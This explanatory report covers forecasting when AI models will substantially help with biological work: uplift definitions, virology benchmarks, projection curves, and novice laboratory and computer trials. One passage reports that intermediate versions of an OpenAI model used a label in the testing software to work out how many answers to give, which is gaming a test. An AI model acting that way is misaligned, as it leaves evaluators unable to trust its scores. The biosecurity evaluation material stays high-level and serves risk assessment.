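# Forecasting AI's biological capabilities and writing rules that last

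## What is being forecast, and who needs the forecast?

Forecasting AI's biological capabilities means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will be able to give people substantial help with biological work, especially work that could do great harm. It draws on both AI research and biosecurity, the field concerned with preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents. In 2023, a White House order called for evaluations of whether AI could make biological and other weapons easier to develop (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Companies and legislators have since written rules whose usefulness depends on whether it can.

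People who make forecasts in this field are often predicting different things. One may be predicting how next year's AI system will score on a biology test, another what an untrained person could do with that system, and a third the chance of a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about how worried to be comes from treating these predictions as the same.

### Two kinds of AI system, two concerns

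General-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields, including biology. Biological AI tools are specialised systems trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, and scientists use them to predict or design biological molecules. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) raised a separate concern about each. A general-purpose model can explain a difficult subject at the reader's level and point out problems the reader did not know to ask about, so it may give more people access to existing dangerous knowledge. A biological AI tool is most useful to people who already have skill and equipment, and it may let them design things that nobody could design before. In Sandbrink's worst case, the two combine to increase both the most harm anyone could do and the number of people able to do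 it.

The distinction is still used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) makes the same division, between "risk from diffusion and risk from amplification", in its account of a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. But the distinction no longer sorts actual systems as well as it did. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed new proteins on its own that worked in laboratory tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that general-purpose models can also operate the specialised tools for users, who give instructions in ordinary language. Sandbrink had also recognised that a specialised tool could make things easier for beginners as well as experts if its designs worked at the first attempt, with no laboratory testing.

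The two kinds still differ in how many developers a forecaster has to watch. A small number of companies build the leading general-purpose models, while biological AI tools come from all over the world. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

Both kinds are "dual use", meaning that the same ability can serve a good purpose or a harmful one. In vaccine research, the usual example, designers want to know how a virus is likely to change so that the vaccine still works when it does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used biological AI tools to predict such changes and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The same knowledge could in principle interest someone who meant harm, and the software would work the same way for them. So a forecast of when AI will be very good at useful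 biology is, to a large extent, also a forecast of when it could be dangerous. It is also not always possible to tell from a request what the user intends. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed five cases in which it had stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons work. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that intent was hard to determine.

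### Capability, uplift and risk

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, "in specific conditions". Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score AI systems and often human experts too. The score measures performance on those questions in that set-up. It can understate what a system will do in use, because extra software that lets a model plan its work and call on other programs can raise its performance well above that of the bare model. A score can also overstate what the system will do. OpenAI published a new set of 100 routine laboratory-data tasks in November 2026, and explained in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that older benchmarks, built around images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

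Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. It can change even when the model stays the same, because it also depends on the people, the task and the resources used for comparison.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, distinguish knowledge-based uplift, which shows in an improved written plan, from what they call "real uplift", which shows in a person's practical ability in the laboratory. The difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and that is hard to convey in writing. A model might greatly improve a person's plan but do little for their ability to carry it out. The team, who ran a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also concede that uplift "is not well defined", and they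 think it becomes clear only once somebody has described the person in question, including their aims and resources.

Who uses the AI matters just as much. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. A government programme with its own experts may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one in a beginner.

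Forecasts of AI's uplift also depend on the baseline against which its help is measured. Most studies use internet access. OpenAI's own safety framework, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), uses the tools available in 2021. A third measure, "marginal risk", counts only what a new model adds to the danger from models and other technologies that people already have. These measures can give opposite impressions of the same system. A model released in 2026 could offer a great deal more than the tools of 2021 but almost nothing more than its predecessor from six months earlier. A prediction of "large uplift by 2028" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies the baseline and who is being helped.

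Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Anterola and colleagues write it as a product:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm if it does. AI is responsible for the difference between N × P × H with AI and without it.

AI capability bears most directly on P, and even that connection is loose. An attempt succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so P is itself a product of the chances at each stage. If a model's help turns an even chance at one stage into a certainty, P doubles, and more help at that stage cannot raise it further. If another stage is close to hopeless for the person concerned, P is still very small after doubling. A model that helped a little at every stage could matter more than one that helped a great deal at a single stage, because the gains multiply.

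N depends mainly on how many people want to cause harm, which no test of an AI system measures. AI could still affect it. Sandbrink notes that if causing harm merely looks more achievable, more groups may try, and one may succeed. H depends on vaccines, disease surveillance and the state of hospitals. Access to the model also matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for how a company releases its model, so the same model carries less risk if the company checks its customers than if anyone can download it for free. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an analysis by Chinese researchers, instead divides risk into what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions, and only the first of these is a fact about the AI system.

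A forecaster can be right about test scores and wrong about uplift, or right about uplift and wrong about risk. Forecasts can also be too high or too low. The Federation of American Scientists warns policymakers against assuming that impressive output means real-world ability, and against assuming that today's obstacles will remain. When Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their own formula to biology, they found too little evidence to support a number and gave N and H no values. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider the step from capabilities to risk estimates the main gap in the evidence. The gap exists partly because an experiment on real weapons work could itself break national law or an international treaty, so researchers use harmless tasks as stand-ins. Much of what governments know is also classified.

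By late 2026, leading models were beating human experts on many biology tests done at a computer. The evidence on hands-on laboratory work was mixed. A large trial had found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant overall advantage, but *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) showed that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held those novices back.

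### Who uses forecasts, and how far ahead they must see

Forecasts are needed mainly because evidence arrives more slowly than new models do. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. A forecast's usefulness depends on how long its user takes to act.

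A company preparing safeguards for its next model has to forecast some months ahead, so that it has time to build and test filters that block dangerous requests and to decide which customers should have access to what. It needs to estimate the capability and uplift of a single model, whose early versions its staff can already try, but the answer is often unclear. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

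Regulators depend on what companies tell them. The European Union's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, receives biological risk assessments from the models' developers. In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the research organisation GovAI finds that these assessments are hard to compare because each company uses its own methods, baselines and reporting format. This also makes forecasting harder, since identifying a trend requires at least two measurements of the same thing.

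Legislators need forecasts that look years ahead, because laws take a long time to pass and should remain useful long afterward. The AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. The evidence legislators rely on is also old. One participant in the Washington meeting observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and dealt with models created in 2022, so a lawmaker relying on it was three years out of date before starting to draft. Legislators also need some view of risk as well as capability, because they have to weigh the danger against how much a restriction would hinder medicine and science.

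A treaty body needs a forecast that covers decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and is still the main international agreement on them. Nobody can confidently predict what AI systems will do in biology in the 2050s. A forecast that far ahead can perhaps indicate which assumptions in a treaty are likely to fail, and it would be unwise to rely on it for more.

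### How people forecast, and what makes a forecast checkable

Four methods are in public use:

- Projecting test scores: take past benchmark results, fit a trend and extend it.
- Controlled trials: give one group AI and another group only the internet, and use the difference as a starting point for judging later models.
- Expert surveys: ask biologists, AI researchers or superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) what they expect and when.
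- Horizon scans: have specialists describe the developments they see coming, usually without numbers.

A horizon scan from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, is a fair example of the last. In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, Teran looks 6 to 18 months ahead and then 2 to 5 years, for an audience of researchers, companies and officials. Teran compares the exercise to a weather forecast on which others can later build a risk assessment. Separating the forecast from the risk assessment is sensible, but a weather forecast gives a percentage chance of rain on a particular day, and anyone can check afterwards whether it rained. Teran expects that within 2 to 5 years language models will "likely" be able to run biological workflows at or beyond the level of human experts. The scan doesn't specify which workflows, who would judge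 the results, or what probability "likely" means, so two well-informed people could disagree at the end of the period about whether it had happened.

A checkable forecast needs a date, a measurable event and a probability. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. This gives a rough time limit, though it covers the present as well as the future. But no event by 2029 could settle whether the increase had been "meaningful", and the 70% is the share of experts who agreed, not the probability that they are right. The survey is useful evidence of what such experts think, but its finding can't be checked as a forecast.

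Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability, an illustrative figure, that before the end of 2028 a randomised trial with at least 100 novices will report that those with AI completed a laboratory task significantly more often than those with only the internet. The most common way to score this prediction is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster scores 0.16 if the trial appears with that result and 0.36 if it does not, while someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25 each time. One score is little evidence of skill, since 60% forecasts should fail four times in ten, but scores over a few dozen questions can distinguish a good forecaster from one who is only confident.

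The forecasts that are easiest to check are the furthest from what people most want to know. A benchmark result can settle a prediction about capability within weeks of a model's release, but testing a prediction about uplift requires a trial, which takes months and a good deal of money. Forecasts of catastrophic risk are hard to check even after years of waiting. If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI-assisted biological disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%, the first would expect about a 90% chance of a decade without one, and the second about 74%, so a quiet decade would do little to show which was right. Ease of checking is probably one reason so much of the public forecasting in this field concerns test scores.

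## Can test scores be projected into the future?

To project a test score, a forecaster plots past scores against each AI model's release date, fits a line or curve to the points, and extends it until it reaches a level that matters, usually the score of human experts. The forecast is the date when it reaches that level. This method needs only published scores, but it assumes that the curve will keep its shape and that something important happens when it reaches the experts' level. Both assumptions have become hard to defend in biology.

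Some forecasters replace the date with training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Models with more training compute generally score higher, so compute is closer to a cause than the date is. But the forecaster must also predict when a company will train a model with that much compute. Training compute also leaves out improvements from other sources. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, extra software for planning and using tools raised models' success rate in programming by almost 40% in late 2024, with no further training.

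Projections are most likely to work while scores are in the middle of a test's range and rising towards a fixed mark. Scores on UK AISI's own biology test, which has more than 280 open-ended questions, once fit that description. Experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 38%. Models scored about 40% below the experts' level in 2022, passed it in early 2024, and were up to 60% above it by late 2025. A forecaster with the early scores might well have predicted that models would pass the experts. But 60% above 38 is about 61 out of 100, and on the biology troubleshooting questions, where experts scored 44%, a lead of almost 90% puts the best models above 80. They can't repeat that gain, because fewer than 20 points are left. UK AISI warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast".

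### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them about why an experiment has gone wrong. Some cover fundamentals, others cover tacit knowledge, and some require interpreting an image. According to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks and runs the test on new models, the VCT leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. The designers also wanted questions whose answers nobody could find online.

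*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Much of this low score may be due to the format, in which the test-taker has to pick out every correct statement to get the point. Suppose a question has five statements (an illustrative number) and an expert judges each one correctly three times out of four. The chance of getting all five right is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%. Someone who is right nine times out of ten would score 59%. So experts can know a lot and still score low, and a moderate improvement in knowledge can raise the score sharply.

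In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AI had therefore already overtaken most experts, the event a projection is supposed to predict, when the test was only a few weeks old. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with that model in September, reports a score of 57.8%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

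These gains don't seem to come from test-taking tricks. SecureBio has a second version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, and both Astra models scored almost the same on the two versions.

The comparison with experts, however, can no longer be used to track improvement. A graph of the percentage of experts outperformed would have reached its maximum of 100% in early 2026, when the best models still got almost half the questions wrong.

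### Where the curve flattens

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI's best VCT score rose by nine points, or about 1.2 points a month. A straight line through those two results reaches 90% about two years later. It also goes on to pass 100%, which is impossible, so forecasters often prefer an S-shaped curve that slows down as it nears the top:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the date, m is the date at which the score passes 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Drawn through the same two results, this curve takes about three years to reach 90%. If a fifth of the questions had wrong or disputed answers, the real ceiling would be nearer 80% and the score would never reach 90%. These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they show how much depends on the choice of curve, which two results can't determine.

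More results would help, but individual scores are noisy. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, which share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, and they scored between about 59% and 62%. That spread is as large as the model's three-point gain over GPT-6 Astra.

Progress also looks different on SecureBio's other tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on pathogens. World-Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

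| OpenAI model | Virology (VCT) | Human pathogens | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | below 57.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 57.8% | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% | slightly above GPT-6 Astra | below GPT-6 Astra |

The first column shows steady progress. The second is almost flat, although a third of the marks are still available. In the third, the score jumped by 14 points and then fell twice. The first fall amounts to about six questions out of 96, so it may not mean much, but a trend line based on the previous two models would have predicted another rise. UK AISI's charts track only the best score so far, so a chart of that type would not show either fall.

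Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, look at single tasks instead of total scores. They use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the chance p of a right answer depends on the gap between ability a and difficulty d:

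p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

The information a question gives about ability is then p × (1 − p), where p is the test-taker's chance of answering correctly. This is greatest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. For a question that a model gets right 99% of the time, it is about 0.01, so an examiner would need about 25 such questions to learn as much as from one that the model gets right half the time.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about leading models, but a harder group still separates them. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. This complicates projections of total scores, because if models already get the easy questions right and are improving only on the hard ones, the total will rise slowly while the ability that matters most grows quickly. A flattening curve is therefore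 poor evidence that progress has slowed.

### What a high score leaves open

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when AI systems score too high for it to distinguish between them or rule out danger. A test can lose one of these uses long before the other. The VCT still distinguishes between models at scores of 61%, but it could no longer rule out danger once models passed the experts' score of about 22%.

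A low score on a good test can support an argument that a model is safe, because a model can't give dangerous help if it lacks the necessary knowledge. A high score removes that argument but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since the person using it may still lack the skill or equipment to act on its answers. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, therefore treat low scores as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and high scores as "highly ambiguous". They give the VCT more weight than tests that resemble a textbook quiz, since it is harder and closer to laboratory practice. Even so, they are reluctant to infer from it that a model would make a beginner more capable, which takes a trial with people to establish.

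Ho and Berg found that AI systems were mostly below expert level on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above it by mid-2025. METR concludes that companies could once point to such tests to help rule out risk, but no longer can. The tests are also poor value, since most benchmarks are "beaten" within months and the VCT cost about $0.4 million to create, by METR's estimate.

Safety training teaches models to refuse some biology questions, so a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. OpenAI has a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with an expert mark of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, apparently below the expert mark, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct. The true figure is probably between the two, and OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated.

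SecureBio corrects for refusals differently, by leaving out the questions a model refuses. That works if the model refuses only a few. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen test and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the remaining questions, which could easily have been unrepresentative. A trend line that mixes raw and corrected scores may reflect changes in companies' refusal policies as much as changes in what their models know.

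### The newest tests

Some older tests still leave room for models to improve. On open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols, GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, or 45% after adjusting for refusals. OpenAI's expert baseline for that test is 54%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of 19. But on 156 troubleshooting questions about unpublished protocols, the model scored 48%, above the 80th-percentile baseline of 36.4%. Models evidently reach "expert level" at different times on similar-sounding tests.

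OpenAI thinks this troubleshooting test may be close to saturation and is considering dropping it. In September 2026 the company replaced two other tests, whose design had proved flawed, with three based on unpublished experimental data, in which a model has to predict results it can't have seen in training. GPT-6 Astra fell short of OpenAI's mark on all three. On one, about how changes to a human protein affect its function, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.30, against a mark of 0.60. Two scores are too few to support a forecast that the mark is two models away, and the mark is provisional. OpenAI set it after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that choosing one is difficult. On a fourth test, which OpenAI kept from its earlier set, the score barely changed, from 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.528 for GPT-6 Astra.

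Replacing a flawed test makes the scores more meaningful, but forecasters lose the historical series. OpenAI had good reasons for dropping the two old tests. On one, some intermediate versions of the model had used a label in the testing software to determine how many correct answers to look for. The other test scored designs against other AI models' predictions, so a high score might have meant only that the new model had learned to copy their mistakes.

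Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) added more tests, with separate sets for its High and Critical levels of biological capability and some for information only. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory tests. In the first, a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public. In the second, it invents new methods for computational biology. In the third, it runs several weeks of laboratory work in simulation. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concerning performance on the simulation. A forecaster could extend a trend in the scores, once there is one, but could not use it to predict when a model's performance would become concerning.

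Anthropic's latest results are also hard to project. The company asked teams of experts to work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding research scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't specify what result would have crossed its threshold. Without that information, nobody outside the company can say how far away the threshold is.

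### When the pace changes

A projection from even a well-fitted curve holds only if progress continues at its past speed. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and potentially up to 3 times as fast. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. If biology scores sped up by the same factor, a score expected in 24 months on the old trend would arrive in about 13 months, or in 8 if the speed-up were threefold.

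METR's estimate may not apply to biology, because it covers one company and tasks with clear specifications, while much of the difficulty in biology lies in ambiguous evidence and slow experiments. OpenAI's VCT scores rose at roughly the same monthly rate from April to September 2026 as from September to November. That is weak evidence, since it comes from a different company and the later gain was no larger than the noise. Still, it suggests that a forecaster shouldn't double the slope of every curve. A wider range of dates, with more of the extra width on the early side, would be more reasonable.

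A change of pace would be easier to spot with a measure that has no ceiling. For cyber tasks, UK AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a model completes half the time, and finds that this length has been doubling about every eight months. This figure has no upper limit, so any acceleration would appear as a shorter doubling time. UK AISI's biology results, however, are mostly scores compared with experts' scores. Anthropic's count of working days also has no ceiling, but it depends on graders' guesses about work that nobody did.

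### Closed models first, open models later

The scores so far come from closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. The company can block requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run the model on their own computers. Its developer can't take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. A forecast that AI will reach some level in biology by a certain date is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it means closed or open-weight models.

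In December 2025, UK AISI, using outside data, estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed models and found that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. If that four-to-eight-month gap still holds and applies to virology, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61% between March and July 2027.

Neither condition is certain. The estimate is a year old, and it describes models' performance in general. The gap in biology could be wider if developers of open models removed hazardous material from the training data. UK AISI sees early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but considers it unclear how well it works in practice. The gap could also be narrower on a particular test if an open model were strong in that subject.

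A closed model's abilities also have more than one arrival date, because an ability may exist inside a company first, then reach selected customers, and become available without restrictions only when an open model catches up. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before the public did and obtained its 61% score with the biological filters switched off, so the score measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, and the version called Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

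UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of an ability and malicious users being able to exploit it. Governments can use this time to prepare. Strong safeguards on closed models can lengthen it, but only until an open model has the same ability. If the gap between closed and open models keeps narrowing, governments will have less time to prepare, even with perfect forecasts of closed models' progress.

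## Do better test scores mean that people can do more in a laboratory?

A benchmark score measures how well a model performs on its own, so a controlled trial is needed to show whether the model makes people more capable. Two teams ran such trials with novices in 2025, using many of the same models. At a computer, novices with AI did far better than those without it, but in a laboratory they were no more likely to finish the core tasks. Researchers still disagree about why.

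### The Active Site trial

The laboratory study is the largest of its kind published so far. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (LLM is short for large language model, the technology behind general-purpose models.) Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

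Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The instructions gave the goal of each task but no method, and staff taught only laboratory safety and, for four hours, how to use AI. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for stages in producing a virus. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). METR, which had a researcher on the team, reports that the result surprised most experts and superforecasters.

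The single tasks look somewhat better for AI. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that people with AI succeeded more often.

| Task | Difference with AI (percentage points) | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (preliminary) | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly (core) | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
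| Virus production (core) | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Four of the five differences favour AI, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear result: 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 6% of the time, just over the conventional limit of 5%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and met the 5% limit. However, one result that strong is not surprising when several tasks are tested, and the team did not adjust for this.

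Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without it, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For example, if 10% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, about 14% would succeed with it, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. This analysis is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, because the team added it after finding that very few people had completed the tasks.

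People with AI also got further before they stopped. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, all except the final step of DNA assembly. They finished cell culture about six days sooner on average.

Success was concentrated in a few people. The published differences and ratios imply that about 18% of the internet group completed DNA assembly and 12% completed virus production. If successes had been distributed at random, about one person in the group would have completed all three core tasks, but five did. This is partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could begin virus production. Ability probably mattered too, since people who scored higher on a reasoning test did better at cell culture. The average result for novices may therefore be a poor guide to what the most capable ones could do with AI, and those are the people a government would worry about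 most.

### What a trial of this size could have missed

When the team planned the trial, it assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people completed them, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

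Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so doubling the odds would raise it to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. Even if AI nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, a trial this size would miss the effect almost two times in three. By the team's planning formula, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that change.

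The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a small one. Its 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. This makes the gap of more than 20 points that the team had planned for unlikely, at least with the models and users in the trial.

Success in the trial was easier than it would be for someone acting alone, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials and could treat the tasks as separate exercises. Other factors may have limited how much AI helped. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, the AI group became less confident that AI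 was helping, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped them.

Practice at using AI might change the result, but the trial found no evidence that more use alone would. Heavy users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users.

### Mistakes made before the hands-on work

Hong and colleagues concluded that strong test scores may overstate how much models help in a physical laboratory. Many readers thought this was because the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill needed to carry out steps that the models could describe correctly. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tested that explanation against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

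They looked at DNA assembly, the one task where the AI group had done worse. The task began with choices that participants could make entirely at a computer, and a wrong choice made success impossible however well they worked afterwards. According to the original analysis, almost everyone had made these choices correctly. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it.

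However, many of the 56 had requested several options that included the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination. Another four had used the right combination but the wrong method. The final attempts of these 31 people could not have worked. Of the 29 who had a chance, 12 succeeded, which is 41% rather than the 21% that the original counts had suggested.

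The models contributed to the errors. Hong and colleagues noticed that people with AI made their first requests sooner than the internet group but were right about equally often, because the models frequently recommended the wrong things. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. The mid-2025 models were also much worse than the 2026 models at answering badly written questions, the kind novices tend to ask.

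This changes what a forecaster can learn from the trial. If novices had failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better models would help them only slowly. But wrong advice about a computer-based problem is the sort of fault that developers fix from one model to the next. If all 31 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people in total would have completed the task instead of 12.

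That sum is an illustration, and it probably overstates AI's benefit. The people who chose correctly may have been the most able or careful in the group, and the others might have failed later for a different reason. The counts also cover only one of the three core tasks and only the people with AI, so they can't show how much the gap between the groups would have widened. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. A model that gives the right advice when researchers test it will not necessarily help a novice who asks the wrong question or ignores the answer. Still, the trial tested models with a known fault that newer models have at least partly lost, so its 5.2% should not serve as an estimate of what novices can do with AI now.

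### The same generation of models at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, all done by computer ("in silico"), with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices worked with AI and some with only the internet. The AI models included several that the Active Site participants also had.

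Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The published headline is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5. On either measure, the effect is too large to be chance.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' average. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks that had expert scores. Experts still scored higher on the third, a test of molecular biology.

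The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On that molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, and novices using AI scored 25%. The novices had to decide which answers to believe, and about half of them expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Novices evidently did not get the full benefit of the ability that a benchmark measures, even before any laboratory work. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%.

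AI gave no advantage on one long virology exercise. People scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a gap too small to show a real difference. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper on which the exercise was based, and they suspect that this turned a search for information into a reading task. The result is uncertain because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. But it fits the general point about baselines that AI's advantage over the internet should shrink when a person already has the right document.

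Ten people answered all the written tests in this study, alternating between working with AI and without it, so the scores depend on very few people. Still, the difference from the Active Site trial is too large for the small sample to explain. A computer task ends when the person submits a correct answer, but in a laboratory the person then has to spend days or weeks carrying it out without spoiling anything.

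### Small trials, and the missing experts

Romero-Severson and colleagues' pilot study at Los Alamos also took place in a real laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in one. Three of the five people with AI completed a three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, a gap that large in its favour would still occur in about one in four such trials. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which makes the effect of AI even harder to judge.

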